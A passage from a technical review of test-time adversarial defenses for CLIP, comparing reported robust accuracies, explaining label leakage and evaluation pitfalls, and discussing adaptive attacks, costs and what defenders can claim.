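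TTC's settings probably differed too. *ReACT-CLIP* also reports a lower clean average for TTC, 62.57% instead of 65.47%. The scoring rule doesn't affect clean images, so it can't explain that gap. The lower average would be consistent with using five counterattack steps at every attack budget, whereas Xing and colleagues used two against weak attacks.

### TTC at 4/255

The spread is wider at the larger budget. The averages for Wang and colleagues weight their four groups of datasets by size.

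| Source | Encoder | Datasets | Attack | TTC's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReACT-CLIP* | ViT-B/32 | 9 | PGD, 100 steps | 31.33% |
| *ReACT-CLIP* | ViT-B/32 | 9 | AutoAttack | 23.56% |
| *ReACT-CLIP* | ViT-B/32 | 12 | PGD, 10 steps | 23.31% |
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 16 | PGD, 10 steps | 20.63% |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 16 | PGD | 8.5% |
| Jang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 8 | PGD, 100 steps | 4.5% |
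| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 16 | AutoAttack, targeted part only | 0.3% |

TTC does far worse on ViT-B/16 in every row, perhaps because its settings don't suit that encoder. Xing and colleagues added counterattack steps against the stronger attack, but Wang and colleagues evidently didn't, since they report the same clean accuracy for TTC at both attack budgets.

Papers also use the name AutoAttack for different tests. Wang and colleagues ran only its targeted version of APGD, which pushes predictions toward particular wrong classes, for 50 steps. On the same encoder, TTC scored 0.3% under this attack and 8.5% under PGD.

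The comparisons below show how much a single choice can change TTC's robust accuracy. The dataset comparison uses Xing and colleagues' own results, averaged over different groups of datasets.

| Choice | Comparison | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ViT-B/32 or ViT-L/14, CIFAR-10 at 1/255 | 43.3% or 18.4% |
| Budget | 1/255 or 16/255, 12 datasets | 32.35% or 5.52% |
| Loss and steps | PGD with 100 steps or Carlini-Wagner with 10, at 4/255 | 31.33% or 22.83% |
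| Attacker's goal | A particular wrong class or a poor image-text match, PGD at 4/255 | 25.4% or 2.7% |
| Datasets | Six general or four specialized ones, at 1/255 | 47.3% or 26.5% |
| TTC's threshold | 0.3 or 0.1, at 1/255 | 43.89% or 18.14% |

When an attack isn't designed around the defense, a larger perturbation budget or more steps doesn't always lower the score. In *ReACT-CLIP*, MAC's average rises from 23.72% at a budget of 1/255 to 33.29% at 4/255. A comparison at a single budget can therefore favor either defense.

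The number of test images matters less than these choices, but it can decide close comparisons. At an accuracy near 40%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 images and about 6 with 240. *ReACT-CLIP* uses 5,000 ImageNet images, five per class, which reduces the margin to about 1.4 points.

### R-TPT

R-TPT's scores agree better once the conditions match, at least on ViT-B/16. All of these are averages under PGD, in percent:

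| Source | Encoder | Datasets | Budget and steps | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 8 | 1/255, 7 steps | 45.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 16 | 1/255, 10 steps | 37.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 8 | 1/255 or 4/255, 7 steps | 47.9 |
| Li and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 8 | 4/255, 100 steps | 35.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 16 | 1/255, 10 steps | 51.2 |
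| *TAME* | ViT-B/16 | 11 | 1/255, 100 steps | 48.9 |
| Jang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 8 | 4/255, 100 steps | 39.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 16 | 4/255 | 35.4 |

(The 45.8% includes the faulty Aircraft scores. Without that error, it is 45.2%.)

On ViT-B/16, the two results at 1/255 differ by 2.3 points and the two at 4/255 by 4.5, although the datasets differ. The 37.6% average for ViT-B/32 is harder to reconcile with the rest. It includes 29.4% on Caltech101, where R-TPT scores 80.9% and 81.6% with the other two encoders in the same paper. With ViT-B/32, R-TPT scores 63.5% on Caltech256, which has more than twice as many classes as Caltech101. The 29.4% may be an error, and a value near 80% would raise the average by about 3 points.

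Matching scores in different papers can come from a single test. The BaP and CSR papers report identical averages for R-TPT on all three encoders, but the papers share authors, so the scores probably come from the same runs.

### How an attack can reveal the right answer

Label leakage inflated DBD's scores, because reversing an attack on an image that CLIP misclassified before the attack can lead to the true class. This leakage can even push robust accuracy above clean accuracy.

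Suppose a test has four images. The table gives the score of the true class minus the highest other score, so a negative number means a wrong answer. The attack lowers this value by 7 for the image itself and by 3 for its altered copies. The defense moves past the average of the copies with λ = 2.5:

corrected value = attacked image + 2.5 × (copies − attacked image)

| Image | Clean | Attacked image | Copies of it | Corrected |
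|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | −6 | −2 | 4 |
| C | −1 | −8 | −4 | 2 |
| D | −5 | −12 | −8 | −2 |

CLIP classifies two of the four images, A and B, correctly, so its clean accuracy is 50%. After the attack and the correction, A, B and C are correct, so robust accuracy is 75%. C becomes correct because the correction overshoots every clean value by 3, which is enough to move C into the right class. If the attacker leaves C unchanged and C's copies score the same as C itself, the correction has no effect on C, so C stays wrong and robust accuracy is 50%.

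*ReACT-CLIP* measured this effect for AOM and Defend-CLIP on 12 datasets with 142,606 test images, roughly a third of which CLIP misclassifies. At its peak, the correction led CLIP to classify about two thirds of those misclassified images correctly after an attack. Without an attack, it fixed almost none of them, so the attack must have supplied the information needed to classify them correctly.

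| Budget | Inflation at Defend-CLIP's published settings | Robust accuracy with leakage at λ = 2.4 and the best noise strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 3.7 points | 73.5% |
| 4/255 | 4.5 points | 81.9% |
| 8/255 | 2.3 points | 80.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.5 points | 85.3% |

CLIP's clean accuracy on these datasets is only 66.5%. AOM and Defend-CLIP leak about equally, except at the weakest budget, where Defend-CLIP's gate leaves a few more images uncorrected. Leakage can also distort the choice of settings. With leaked answers included, accuracy kept rising with λ, so tuning the defense on this score would have led to the largest value tested.

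### The corrected protocol and a remaining gap

*ReACT-CLIP* does not attack images that CLIP already misclassifies, but it still runs the defense on them and counts them in the average. Under this protocol, no setting in the same sweep exceeded 66.5%.

The corrected protocol removes the answers leaked from CLIP's mistakes, but a defense can still score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Under it, AOM averages 50.60% on clean images and 55.86% under attack at 1/255. On CIFAR-10, AOM scores 55.10% on clean images and 74.26% at 4/255. AOM applies its correction to every image and damages many clean ones that CLIP had classified correctly. Attacking the same images gives the correction a useful direction to reverse.

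Robust accuracy usually counts an image as correct only if the defended system classifies it correctly both before and after the attack. Under this definition, AOM's CIFAR-10 score would fall by at least 19 points, to 55.10% or less.

### Which other defenses are exposed?

Leakage is most likely in defenses that move an embedding past the average of its copies or away from where the attack put it. If a defense's robust accuracy exceeds undefended CLIP's clean accuracy, the difference is a lower limit on the leakage, because the excess must come from images that CLIP originally misclassified.

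ATAC averaged 80.94% under attack, while undefended CLIP averaged 62.57% on clean images, so at least 18.4 points of ATAC's score are leakage. The same calculation for DBD on ViT-B/16 gives at least 24.9 points, which is close to the 25.6 points that DBD's score fell when the attack used CLIP's own predictions instead of the true labels.

The effect is smaller for BaP but still appears on some datasets. With ViT-B/32, BaP scores 19.8% on attacked aircraft images, compared with 17.3% for undefended CLIP on clean ones. With ViT-B/16, it scores 52.8% on attacked PCAM images, compared with 48.4% for undefended CLIP on clean ones.

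TTC also moves away from the attacked embedding and could leak in the same way, but its averages stay below CLIP's clean accuracy, so we can't tell from this comparison how much. Plain averaging over views doesn't move past the average, so it should leak less. R-TPT's scores rose slightly when Liu and colleagues removed the true labels from the attack, which supports this.

### Tasks where guessing scores 50%

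A dataset can also inflate an average without any leakage. On PCAM, which has two classes, TTC scores 52.85% on attacked images and 52.73% on clean ones, both about the level of guessing. Because undefended CLIP scores 0.08% under attack, this still counts as a gain of 52.77 points, TTC's fourth largest among the 16 datasets.

One way to account for this is to measure how far a score lies between guessing and perfection:

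(accuracy − guessing rate) / (100% − guessing rate)

For TTC on attacked PCAM images, this gives (52.85 − 50)/50, or 5.7%. On Food101, which has 101 classes, TTC's score only falls from 57.84% to 57.4%.

Including PCAM, a dataset where CLIP can barely do the task, can change which defense has the higher average. In Xing and colleagues' comparison at 1/255, Hedge Defense averages 13.81% and Anti-adversary 12.01%. Without PCAM, Hedge Defense falls to 11.7% and Anti-adversary rises to 12.5%.

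The problem is milder on EuroSAT, where TTC scores 12.19% under attack, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

### What makes a score comparable

Researchers who publish a robust accuracy should report:

- the encoder, its weights, the prompts, and undefended CLIP's clean and attacked accuracy on each dataset
- the number of test images, how they chose them, and whether the attack came before or after resizing
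- the attack's budget, steps, step size, loss and restarts, and which parts of AutoAttack they ran
- whether the attack targeted plain CLIP or the whole defended system
- every setting of the defense, and whether any of them changed with the attack budget
- which images they attacked, whether the attack used true labels, and how they counted images that were wrong from the start
- the spread over several runs if the defense is random
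- the average with and without datasets where clean accuracy is close to guessing

Publishing the attacked images and the answer for each one would also let other researchers recalculate a score under a different counting rule without repeating the attack.

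## Is a defense worth having if it stops only attackers who do not know of it?

A score from an attack on plain CLIP shows only how a defense fares against attackers who ignore it. A defense that stops only these attackers can still be worth running if it takes little compute and does not lower accuracy on clean images. But claiming that a defense stops these attackers is much narrower than claiming it is robust, and some attackers who know nothing about the defense succeed far more often than the PGD attack used in most papers.

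### The two positions

Researchers who propose test-time defenses usually assume that the attacker has CLIP's weights but crafts the image without knowing what defense will be applied to it. Wang and colleagues make this assumption for TAPT, Xing and colleagues for TTC, and Sheng and colleagues for R-TPT. They argue that anyone can download CLIP, but outsiders can't see what a user does with it.

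Evaluators have objected since at least 2018 to relying on an attacker's ignorance of the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and Croce and colleagues all call for attacks that take the defense into account. Cryptographers have a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A defender can replace a leaked key in seconds, but would have to find a new method if the method itself were the secret that leaked.

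The two sides are partly answering different questions. Defenders may want to know how many of the attacks in circulation would succeed, while evaluators ask whether a harmful perturbation exists within the budget. Both call the result robust accuracy, so readers can easily confuse them.

### How long could the defense stay secret?

A defense can most plausibly stay secret when an attacker gets one try and no feedback. Someone who posts an altered picture to get past unknown content filters can't test it on each filter first. They might reasonably optimize the picture against plain CLIP, in which case a site with an unusual defense may be safe.

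A defense is harder to keep secret when the attacker can send many images and see the answers. Response time alone may reveal it. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* reports that CSR takes 4.16 milliseconds for a clean image and 26.18 for an attacked one, while R-TPT takes about 176 for either. An attacker who averages out network delays could tell these defenses apart, and with CSR could also tell which images pass the gate. The defender could hide this by delaying every answer to match the slowest.

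The attacker can also guess the defense, because the methods are public and often come with code and default settings. TAPT's release includes the precomputed values it needs for the ViT-B/16 encoder, which attackers can download too.

Keeping only a defense's settings secret helps little if it works about equally well with many of them. Varying CSR's detection threshold between 0.78 and 0.86 changed clean accuracy by 1.2 points and robust accuracy by 1.1. That makes CSR easy to deploy, but an attacker can aim for a similarity above 0.86, which passes every threshold in that range.

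Once someone publishes the code for an adaptive attack, anyone can run it, even without the skill to design one. Such an attack can also be fast; Su and Balogh's attack on ATAC took about 0.65 seconds per image.

### What uninformed attackers can already do

An attacker who knows nothing about the defense can still expect the image to be cropped, resized or compressed. The DI² attack accounts for this by randomly resizing and padding the image before computing some of its gradients. It works like EOT with one random draw per step and was designed to make perturbations transfer to other models.

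Kim and Um used the ViT-B/32 encoder to test DI² and other attacks on several defenses, including MTA, which combines the embeddings of up to 127 views. The table shows average robust accuracy in percent on ten datasets. The perturbation budget is 4/255 for every attack except Carlini-Wagner, which limits the perturbation's total length instead.

| Attack | Plain CLIP | TTC | MTA | R-TPT | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
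| PGD, 100 steps | 0.0 | 6.8 | 25.8 | 37.5 | 45.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | 42.3 | 31.7 | 41.4 | 47.5 |
| AutoAttack | 0.1 | 8.4 | 32.5 | 43.4 | 47.4 |
| DI² | 0.0 | 5.1 | 14.5 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| Adaptive attack on MAC | 0.0 | 2.4 | 29.8 | 36.2 | 17.5 |

DI² roughly halves the scores of MTA, R-TPT and MAC compared with PGD, although it wasn't designed to attack any of them. This may be because DI² trains the perturbation to survive geometric changes, which MAC mainly depends on. Without its small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale, MAC's accuracy under PGD falls from 45.2% to 6.0%.

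TTC's scores range from 5.1% to 42.3% across attacks that do not account for it. Anyone measuring how well a defense resists uninformed attackers should therefore run several standard attacks and count an image as correct only if CLIP classifies it correctly under every one.

The attacker's goal can matter as much as the choice of attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, CSR scored 60.3% under a PGD attack that used the true class, 49.7% under one without labels and 46.9% under one that aimed for a particular wrong class. Its lead over the fine-tuned encoder FARE shrank from 14.1 points under the true-class attack to 0.2 under the targeted one, and FARE was 1.3 points ahead under AutoAttack's targeted version. On clean images, CSR scored 62.5% and FARE 48.0%. An attack without labels gives CSR less information to exploit about the correct class.

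### Could one attack beat several defenses?

Kim and Um's adaptive attack on MAC gives some evidence of how well an attack built for one defense works on other models. At each step, it runs the image through MAC's views and counterattacks, then increases the loss of the averaged prediction. It reduces MAC's accuracy by 27.7 points and also fools plain CLIP on practically every image. TTC's accuracy falls to 2.4%, but R-TPT's is only 1.3 points lower than under PGD, and MTA's is 4.0 points higher. DBD's adaptive attack transferred even less well, since plain CLIP still classified 81% of those images correctly in the test at 4/255.

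MAC's 17.5% may be too high. The attack uses BPDA and treats the defense as the identity function when computing gradients. If that includes the geometric changes, as the description implies, the gradient for a view shifted by up to 4% of the image's width is applied up to nine pixels from the correct position. These changes are differentiable, so the attacker could compute gradients through them instead.

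To beat several defenses, the attacker would include all of them in the objective:

maximize Σₖ E[ L(Dₖ(x + δ), c) ], subject to |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel value

Here each Dₖ is CLIP with one of the defenses, and E averages over that defense's random choices. Plain CLIP can be one of the systems. Attacking every system at each step would be slow, but the attacker could pick one at random for each step. Once the image fools a system, further increases in that system's loss should not count toward the attack's objective, or the attack may make too little progress on the others.

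The defenses sometimes require different perturbations, but these can overlap. Let o be the score of the right class minus that of a wrong one for the attacked image, and a the same difference averaged over its altered copies. The attack fools plain CLIP if o is below 0, and a defense that averages the copies if a is below 0. It fools a correction that moves past the average with λ = 2.5 if

o + 2.5(a − o) < 0, which means a < 0.6 · o

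An ordinary attack with o = −5 on the image and a = −1 on its copies fails against the correction, which gives +5. A more even attack with o = −1 and a = −0.7 beats all three, because the correction gives −0.25. To beat the correction, an attack must affect the copies at least 60% as much as the image. It is an open question whether a perturbation within the budget can do this for most images, and testing it would require optimizing an attack on the image and its copies jointly.

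### When "black-box" means the same weights

Wang and colleagues list DI as their black-box attack on TAPT, which should mean that the attacker lacked CLIP's weights, but they don't say what other model they used to compute the attack. At 1/255, DI reduced the accuracy of plain CLIP with ViT-B/16 to an average of 7.1% over 11 datasets, nearly as low as PGD did.

On Caltech101, Wang and colleagues report that TAPT with separate text and image prompts scored 80.5% under DI and 79.0% under PGD. The same kind of prompts without test-time tuning scored 67.7% and 65.3%. Wang and colleagues don't name a separate source model for DI. If they computed it on CLIP itself, these results cover a second attack but don't show how TAPT performs when the attacker lacks the weights. Kim and Um don't name a separate source model for DI² either, and they don't call it black-box.

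### Large vision-language models

Models such as LLaVA answer questions about pictures by passing the output of an image encoder to a language model. LLaVA uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder at 336 × 336 pixels. TTC and CSR return an ordinary image, so they can run in front of such a model. R-TPT tunes a prompt for a fixed list of classes, which captioning doesn't have.

The table shows scores on attacked images, all at 16/255. The top three rows come from *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, and the other two come from Wang and colleagues, who introduced BaP.

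| Model and task | Attack | No defense | TTC | CSR | BaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions | V-Attack | 21.3 | 24.1 | 64.3 | – |
| LLaVA, questions | V-Attack | 22.6 | 27.3 | 65.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL, captions | M-Attack | 18.0 | 21.0 | 57.0 | – |
| LLaVA, captions | M-Attack | 21.1 | 23.8 | – | 24.6 |
| LLaVA, captions | FOA-Attack | 19.1 | 20.0 | – | 23.6 |

CSR gains about 40 points in each test, while BaP gains 3.5 and 4.5. The BaP test used only 100 images, so gains this small could be due to chance. The CSR tests on LLaVA used 300 images and a language model as the judge, while the BaP test used a different scoring method, so scores from the two papers are not strictly comparable. Undefended LLaVA scores exactly 100 on clean images in both papers, which suggests that the scores measure agreement with the model's usual output rather than correctness.

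V-Attack computed its perturbations on LLaVA's own encoder, so the attacker lacked only the language model. The Qwen2.5-VL test is closer to a true transfer attack, because Qwen2.5-VL has its own image encoder and M-Attack uses several other models to make its perturbations. CSR's result on this test is the best evidence in these papers that a test-time defense can help against an attacker without the target's weights. But it is a single test, and M-Attack isn't designed to evade CSR.

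CSR also barely changes the output for clean images, scoring 99.2 on captions and 98.7 on questions. TTC lowers both scores to between 87 and 88, a large loss compared with its gains of 3 to 5 points under attack.

### What the defense costs to run

The table gives the number of passes through the image encoder that each method needs, based on its steps. An implementation may avoid a few passes by reusing results. Times are in milliseconds per image. Those shared by the CSR and BaP papers were measured on an RTX 4090 graphics card, and Kim and Um's were measured on an A100.

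| Defense | Forward passes | Backward passes | RTX 4090 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 1 | 0 | 3.4 | 60 |
| Average of nine views (TTE) | 9 | 0 | 5.4 | – |
| TTC, two steps | 5 | 2 | 33–35 | 80 |
| CSR, image passes the gate | 2 | 0 | 4.2 | – |
| CSR, image flagged | 6 | 3 | 26.2 | – |
| BaP, image passes the gate | 1 | 0 | 3.8 | – |
| BaP, image flagged | 5 | 3 | 57.4 | – |
| MAC, two views | 14 | 8 | – | 140 |
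| R-TPT, 64 views | 64 | 0 | 176 | 6,730 |

R-TPT needs no backward pass through the image encoder, but it must run the text encoder for every class, both to tune the prompt and to use it. Its running time therefore grows with the number of classes, which may partly explain why its reported times differ so much. Kim and Um also measured 3.57 seconds per image for TAPT, while the TAPT paper reports an extra 0.095 to 0.166 seconds on the same type of card. Even plain CLIP takes 18 times as long in Kim and Um's test as on the RTX 4090, so their times probably include a large fixed overhead that makes the extra time for TTC and MAC look relatively small.

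At the RTX 4090 speeds, a service that classifies a million images a day would need 56 minutes of computing for plain CLIP, 1.5 hours for TTE and over 9 hours for TTC. R-TPT would need 49 hours, or more than two cards running all day. CSR would need between 1.2 and 7.3 hours, depending on how many images it flags. An attacker could exploit this by sending many images that trigger the gate, since a flagged image takes 6 times as long as a clean one with CSR and 15 times with BaP.

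Memory can also be a constraint. Kim and Um measured 8.87 GB per image for TAPT and 1.89 GB for R-TPT, compared with about 0.25 GB for TTC and MAC. Purifying pixels with a diffusion model is by far the slowest approach. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, DiffPure took over 6,000 times as long as plain CLIP.

### What a defender can claim

| Attack in the test | What a high score supports |
|---|---|
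| One standard attack on plain CLIP | The defense undoes that attack's perturbations, including reused ones |
| Several standard attacks on plain CLIP, keeping the worst result for each image | Resistance to an attacker who has CLIP's weights but ignores the defense |
| Attacks computed on other models | Resistance to an attacker without the weights or query access |
| Repeated queries to the defended system | Resistance to an attacker who can experiment on it within that number of queries |
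| Strong adaptive attacks on the whole system | Robustness in the usual sense, with the score as an upper bound |

If a share q of attackers know the defense, the accuracy to expect on attacked images is

(1 − q) · (accuracy under uninformed attacks) + q · (accuracy under adaptive attacks)

MAC scores 45.2% under PGD and 17.5% under the adaptive attack, so its average score is 39.7% if a fifth of attackers are informed and 23.0% if four fifths are. If the uninformed attackers use DI² instead of PGD, the 39.7% falls to 20.5%. The share of informed attackers is hard to measure and would probably rise as a defense becomes more popular, so a defender can't assume that a paper's score will hold over time.
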